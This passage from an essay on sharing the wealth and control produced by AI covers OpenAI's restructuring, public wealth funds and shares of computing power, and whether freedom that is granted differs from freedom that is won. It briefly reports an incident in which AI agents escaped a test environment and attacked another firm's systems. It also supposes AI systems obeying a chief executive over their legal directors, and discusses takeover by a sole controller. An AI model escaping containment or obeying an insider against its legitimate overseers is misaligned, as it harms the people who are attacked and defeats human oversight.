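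The restructuring took effect in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A special class of share lets the foundation appoint and remove the company's directors. Jennings and Bonta also required those directors to ignore investors' returns when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.

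### Whether the promise was weakened or secured

Critics say the foundation gave up its right to all profits above the cap, the most valuable part of the 2019 promise. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this expropriation and does not expect OpenAI to honour the warrant either.

Others can point out that the nonprofit now owns actual assets. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year as the largest charity in the United States, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions he secured would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose. Even Not For Private Gain calls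 the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, though it says the outcome is still contrary to the charitable mission.

Which side is right about the money depends partly on how rich OpenAI becomes. In an invented example that leaves out the warrant, the old caps would have let investors and staff receive $200 billion in total. If the company were worth $250 billion, the nonprofit would get $50 billion under the caps and $65 billion from a 26 percent stake. If it were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9.8 trillion under the caps and $2.6 trillion from the stake. The exchange therefore costs the nonprofit the most if AI makes the company extraordinarily rich. However, if the caps had risen by 20 percent a year for 20 years, investors and staff could have taken $7.7 trillion, leaving the nonprofit with $2.3 trillion, slightly less than the stake.

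So far the foundation has spent very little of its wealth. It gave about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025 percent of its year-end assets. Giving has since grown, with $1 billion in grants approved over the past eight months, according to 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site. The assets have probably grown too. OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a reported value of $1.25 trillion and plans to list its shares in 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

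The foundation's control may be weaker than it looks. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they mostly supervise themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, notes that the foundation added its second director from outside the company's board only about six weeks before the deadline. That director is Paul Christiano, who devised the example of the nobles and peasants. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that experts warn the company could make the decisions in practice. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

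Without outside enforcement, OpenAI would probably have carried out a plan that gave the nonprofit no control and left the attorneys general almost no authority over the company. The agreement signed by the California Department of Justice (2025) sends disputes to a San Francisco court and ends only if both sides consent. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, which gives the department time to object. The department is also investigating the company, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another firm's systems.

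But the foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the special share. If it did, the foundation would lose control of the company but keep its income. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the foundation could also sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's board.

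Humanity is the official beneficiary but receives no income and has no control. People receive whatever the foundation's directors choose to fund, such as disease research. Only Delaware voters can elect the state official who represents everyone else.

### Public funds, computing power and space

A public wealth fund could pay people directly. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if the technology severely disrupts the economy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a similar American Equity Fund in 2021. Each year it would take 2.5 percent of the value of every large company, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of private land, in cash. Altman estimated that within a decade each of 250 million American adults could receive about $13,500 a year.

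If the fund passed on every share and nobody sold any, recipients would together own more than half of each large company after 28 years. This could give them control if the shares carried votes and recipients voted together. But each year's payment would give one adult only a ten-billionth of each company, and many people would probably sell.

The fund would also pay only Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues make this objection to national taxes in general, because most of the benefit goes to citizens of the country that collects them. The Azerbaijani girl in Bostrom and colleagues' example would share the risk of AI but receive nothing from the fund.

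Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to limit how far politicians could change the tax. Such an amendment may still leave the payments to residents unprotected. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the capital of the state's oil fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but it does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

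In 2024 Altman suggested that, instead of money, each person might receive a share of a future AI model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. Victoria, the vegetarian in Ord's example, could use hers to develop better meat substitutes, and a million people who shared her view could pool their shares. But if a share is an account on a company's machines, the company can refuse requests it dislikes or close the account. People would be in a stronger position if they owned the chips and the power supply.

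Proposals to share claims on space have made the least progress. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, and the 1979 Moon Agreement calls for countries to share the benefits of the Moon's resources fairly. Fewer than 20 countries have joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The agreement also promises the benefits to states rather than to their citizens.

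### Income and control

*Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing the profits from AI and sharing decisions about it as separate aims. For moral trade, the difference matters more as power becomes more concentrated. Today Victoria can turn income into help for the poor because many sellers of food and medicine will take her money, whatever her reasons. A controller that owned everything would be the only seller. If it paid the hedonist $1 million a year but refused to sell galaxies for artificial bliss, the hedonist could live in luxury but could not advance their cause, and would have nothing to offer the settler in a trade.

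A vote alone does not solve this problem, because moral trade requires that people can direct their own share of the resources without first persuading a majority. Suppose a tenth of a company's shareholders want to use its AI for a project that the rest find repugnant. They would lose every vote nine to one and direct none of the computing power. If they instead held a tenth of the computing power, they could carry out a smaller version of the project or agree to drop it in exchange for something else.

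| Scheme | What people would get | Who could change the terms | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Spending on their behalf | The firm and the distributor | The distributor, in court |
| OpenAI's 2019 cap | Spending on their behalf | OpenAI and its investors | Attorneys general, in court |
| OpenAI Foundation | Spending on their behalf | Mainly the foundation's board | Attorneys general, in court |
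| Altman's equity fund | Cash and shares | Congress, within constitutional limits | American courts and voters |
| Shares of computing power | Use of AI | Whoever runs the machines | Courts, or owners who hold the chips |
| Moon Agreement | Benefits paid to states | The member states | No court |

### If no court could compel payment

None of these schemes would reliably bind a firm or government that could ignore the courts. The foundation can replace OpenAI's directors only because managers, banks and judges would recognise the new ones. If the company's AI systems obeyed its chief executive rather than the new directors, the special share would give the foundation no control over the company.

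Chips that people physically possess are a partial exception, because a controller would have to seize them or cut off their electricity. That might deter a government only slightly stronger than its citizens. A sole controller with an army of robots could probably collect the chips easily, and would soon have better ones anyway.

The timing of a scheme's payments may therefore matter more than the wording of its contract. Under the Windfall Clause, a firm would make its largest payments only after it had become enormously rich, when courts may be least able to collect them. Altman's fund would transfer shares to people every year from the start. A firm that later escaped the law could still make those shares worthless, but by then people could have exchanged some of them for land, machines or chips of their own, and the firm would have had less wealth to help it escape.

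## Granted pluralism and won pluralism

People who bought land, machines and chips before anyone escaped the law might end up with exactly what a generous controller would have given them. Ada could own the same galaxy, make the same trades with Ben and get the same results in two different worlds. In the granted world, a controller could take the galaxy back but chooses not to. In the won world, Ada and her neighbours have enough power of their own to keep what they hold.

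Suppose for now that both arrangements last equally long. A hedonist who cares only about how much bliss exists would value the two worlds equally. Ada might value them differently if she minds living at somebody else's discretion.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends an idea of freedom that he traces to ancient Rome. One agent dominates another if it can interfere at will in the other's choices, by removing an option, changing it, lying about it or threatening to do any of these. People are free only if they have adequate protection against such power in the choices that matter most for a good life, such as where to live and whom to associate with. Pettit's test is whether they could look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

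The argument starts from a slave whose kindly master lets the slave do anything.

1. The slave is unfree even if the master never interferes.
2. Interference can't explain this, because there is none.
3. The explanation must be the master's power to interfere at will.
4. A controller has the same power over everyone who holds a share.
5. So people in the granted world are unfree, however generous the controller is.

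The example may prove less than it seems to. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who says that many things are wrong with slavery at once. Readers who call the slave unfree may be thinking of the slave's low status, or of how often kindly masters died, went bankrupt or lost their tempers.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the third step. On their view, only prevention makes people unfree, so a power to interfere matters to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule a nearby village but only wants to be left alone. The villagers seem about as free as they would be without him. Most slaves are much less free than the villagers because masters usually interfere and slaves often have to flatter them to prevent it.

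Pettit answers that in the granted world somebody can already take Ada's galaxy, whereas in the won world somebody might one day become able to. If the chance of losing the galaxy is 1 percent in both worlds, Ada has the same reason to worry about losing it in each. But Pettit thinks that in the granted world she can also complain of being under another's power, however small the chance of loss becomes.

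This shows a real difference between the worlds, but not how much it matters. Ada might reasonably accept a controller if doing so would reduce her risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, though someone who cared more about independence might reasonably refuse.

Two other philosophers, Niko Kolodny and Thomas Simpson, object that Pettit's standard would leave nobody free, because anyone's neighbours could unite against them. Pettit replies that Ada's neighbours do not form an agent with power over her just because they might unite, but they would if each knew that the others would support an attack. He compares them to racists in a café who each know that the rest would back them in ordering a stranger to leave. By this standard, the won world doesn't guarantee Ada's freedom. If her neighbours all despise her project and know that they agree, they may dominate her as thoroughly as a controller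 would.

Kolodny prefers a different complaint, that one person ranks as another's inferior. He thinks this complaint makes sense only between individual human beings, so it would apply to a human dictator but not to a government, and presumably not to an AI system. Pettit's complaint applies to all three.

For Pettit, Ada's freedom depends on the power a controller has now, not on how she got her galaxy. If a controller gave it to her and then lost the ability to take it back, she would be as free of that controller as if she had won it. An AI enforcer could stop the controller from taking it back, but the enforcer might dominate her itself if it had wide discretion. In one of Pettit's examples, lifeguards dominate the people on a beach if they have unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim.

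### Seizing power in order to share it

The past does matter if the controller took power without other people's consent. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that there is something illegitimate about a project that gathers enough power to take over the world, even if everyone ends up happy with how it uses that power. Countries, organisations and individuals that had some say over the future suddenly have none. He contrasts this with persuading people to share your values, or earning money by selling them things they want. He suggests that taking such power might violate people's rights, break faith with them as fellow cooperators, or simply be what a bad person would do, but he doesn't settle on one moral theory to explain the wrong.

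If he is right, a usurper who hands out galaxies is partly returning what it took. Suppose Ada had a fair claim to a ten-billionth of the reachable universe before the takeover and receives the same share afterwards. She has her own property back, and the controller arguably still owes her something for the time she had no say.

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would reply that a takeover can be right if every alternative is worse. Suppose two groups are racing for control and one of them will certainly win. The kinder group has a 60 percent chance of sharing if it wins, and the other has a 10 percent chance. If the kinder group withdraws to avoid doing wrong, everyone else's chance of getting a share falls to 10 percent.

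Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single dominant project might be inevitable, or even the best option available, and he calls his essay deliberately one-sided. But he worries that well-meaning people seldom imagine themselves abusing power. If two competing groups each think they are the kinder one, at least one is mistaken, and both have a reason to race harder and may stop looking for ways to keep power divided. Consequentialists can also favor divided power. Forethought defends having many powerholders purely because of the results it expects, and adds that counting unfairness and illegitimacy would probably strengthen the case.

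### Why elites extended the vote

If one of the two worlds could outlast the other, it matters why the powerful share. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites answered demands for reform with the vote, rather than money alone, because nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying once the danger of revolution had passed.

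Suppose poor people live on 10 units a year without help and 16 with it. They could get 13 a year by revolting, since fighting destroys part of what they seize. They value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's, so a revolt is worth 130 to them. The elite can help them now, but it will help in later years only if a revolt is possible again. If the chance of that is 10 percent each year, the elite's offer is worth about 111, and the poor would revolt. The vote would let them set taxes every year, which is worth 160 to them, so the elite grants it.

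If a revolt is possible in 60 percent of years, the offer of help is worth about 138. People accept it, and the elite keeps its power. A frequent threat of revolt can therefore make the elite's promises believable without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state before it became a democracy. In their model, an elite that never faces a revolt gives neither money nor votes.

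A statement by the British prime minister Earl Grey supports their reading. When he introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Their model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away, on the grounds that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed parties. But France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after introducing it for all men.

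*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) explains how an elite could gain from sharing the vote even if nobody threatened it. Suppose a town has 100 voters and 100 units to spend. A politician can give about 2 units each to the 51 voters needed to win, or build sewers worth 1.5 units to everyone, and the gifts win the election. If 1,000 people can vote, the same money gives 501 of them only 0.2 units each, so the politician who promises sewers wins. The original voters received an average of 1 unit each from the gifts and now get 1.5, so most of them may favour letting others vote.

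British spending fits this account fairly well. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. An elite that mainly wanted to buy off the poor would probably have raised poor relief instead, though it could also have helped them less directly, such as by legalising strikes. Lizzeri and Persico consider their explanation compatible with fear of revolt.

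Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the fear explanation on European countries between 1820 and 1938. Nobody can observe a ruler's fear directly, so they counted revolutionary events in other countries, which could inspire people at home and alarm their rulers. One extra event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major reform. With that increase, a 10 percent chance of reform would become about 16 percent. Countries close to revolutions might have been readier for reform anyway, but such hidden differences could explain the whole result only if they mattered at least 2.5 times as much as the factors Aidt and Jensen controlled for, which included income, education and war.

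Other evidence is mixed. *Democratization and the threat of revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2025) reports that many studies link reform to unrest but that studies of stock-market reactions disagree. In Treisman's worldwide study of transitions, Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fit only about 5 percent of cases. Fear of revolution may have done more to widen the vote in Europe than to end dictatorships elsewhere.

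Both explanations give a sole controller little reason to share power, because it has no revolt to fear and no politicians to discipline. A controlling group might have more reason, since its members could want outsiders to vote if their own leaders were buying the support of a few members and neglecting the rest. Voting rights granted for this reason might outlast those granted from fear, because public works such as sewers remain useful after the threat of revolt has passed.

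### Organisation or origin

If struggle itself makes pluralism durable, democracies that people fought for should last longer than those that elites handed down. The Watson Institute's *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018) describes a study of 112 new democracies in 80 countries by the sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar. He found that the longer people had mobilised before the transition, the more likely the new democracy was to survive, contrary to the older view that mass movements seldom create lasting democracies.

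Kadivar attributes this mainly to organisation. People who keep up an unarmed campaign for years have to build lasting organisations, which later supply leaders and restrain the new government. He and two colleagues give a similar explanation in *The Long March*, a working paper that links long unarmed campaigns to more democratic government after the transition, including wider participation and greater equality.

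If this is right, winning pluralism is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to last. A crowd that topples a ruler in a week has won its freedom but may have no organisations to defend it. People who were given their rights could build such organisations afterwards.

The evidence does not fully separate organisation from other causes. Countries where people can campaign for years may already have had strong unions and churches, which would have protected democracy anyway. Alemán and Yang's *A Duration Analysis of Democratic Transitions and Authoritarian Backslides* used global data from 1970 to 1999 and found that mobilisation helped bring democracy about, but that economic development was by far the best guarantee of its survival. *The Best Chance for Democratic Success* (2023), a review of Kadivar's later book, points out that some democracies have lasted for decades after only short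 campaigns, and that the book does not explain why. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026) reports that the power of mass movements to bring about democracy has also changed over time. That power could change again if a ruler no longer needed human soldiers or workers.

### How a grant becomes something won

A natural experiment in France gives better evidence that a grant can create organisation. In 1831 the monarchy let about 2.7 million men vote in local elections, while only 200,000 could vote in national ones. Each village with fewer than 300 inhabitants had 30 voters, so a fifth of the inhabitants could vote in a village of 150. In villages of 300 to 1,000 inhabitants, a tenth could vote.

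If voting changed people, the trend in their later behaviour should also differ between villages above and below 300 inhabitants. *Peasants into Citizens* (Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas, 2024) found that it did. Villages where a larger share of people had been able to vote received more newspapers in 1847. They also resisted Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte's coup more strongly in 1851 and cast more votes against him in the two plebiscites that followed. All men could vote in those plebiscites, so the difference probably came from earlier experience of voting.

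Voting had made some villages more willing to defend the republic, but they had no army, and their resistance failed. Bonaparte's tribunals tried nearly 27,000 people, and he won both plebiscites with over 90 percent support.

Recipients of galaxies would start with much more than a vote. If they began with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 3 percent a year while the controller's grew by 2 percent, they would own half of everything after about 470 years. If they turned some of that wealth into defences and alliances, the controller might eventually be unable to take back what it had given. The controller would also face social pressure again. Cotton-Barratt thinks such pressure is a large part of what keeps people decent, and that very powerful people escape it.

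A controller with foresight might prevent all this. The French government gave larger towns proportionally fewer voters partly because it thought they were hostile and better able to rebel. A controller could similarly hand out comforts freely but ban private defences, restrict communication between galaxies, or confiscate any growth above a ceiling. It could also design its grants to win support against its rivals. Kings sometimes gave commoners the vote to weaken the nobles, and Bonaparte presented himself as the champion of votes for all men.

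Restrictions on recipients would also reduce the gains from trade. Recipients who can't pool their resources can't pay for consensus goods together, and without free communication they will struggle to find partners with unusual values. Most of the abilities that let recipients trade well would also let them resist the controller, so a controller that wanted the full gains would have to accept that its power might shrink.

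### Those who could never have bargained

Comparing two worlds with the same shares leaves out what people did to win those shares. Ada's neighbours may have fought a war or threatened to ruin other people's galaxies. In the example of the vote, revolt brings poor people 13 units a year instead of 16 because fighting destroys the other three. Groups that can do more harm can also get more by making threats. A group that could wreck a tenth of all resources might obtain nearly a tenth in exchange for peace, whatever its values. A controller that chose to share could avoid both problems.

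Granted pluralism could also include those who could never have insisted on being included. Britain's 1832 reform, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute mainly to fear of revolution, increased the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. They think fear best explains the later extensions of the vote to poorer men, but that other causes, such as changing social values, contributed more to votes for women. Women were able to campaign for the vote, whereas animals and people not yet born cannot campaign at all, and a sect of 20 people is too small to frighten anyone, however long it campaigns.

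In the won world, animals would depend on owners who cared about them. Suppose ten groups each hold a tenth of all resources and each have an independent 10 percent chance of caring about animals. The chance that at least one group cares is about 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single controller drawn from the same population. But if only one group cares and it spends a tenth of its share on animals, they get 1 percent of all resources. A controller that cared could set aside far more for them before dividing the rest.

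Pettit's complaint about domination gives little reason to prefer either world for animals, because they will always depend on somebody's goodwill. But if a controller gives the small sect a galaxy, its members can start to build defences they could never have built without it.

People born later could eventually defend their own shares too, but somebody would have to keep those shares for them until then. A controller could reserve galaxies and hand them over as each generation grew up. In the won world, the present owners would have to give up galaxies they might have fought for.
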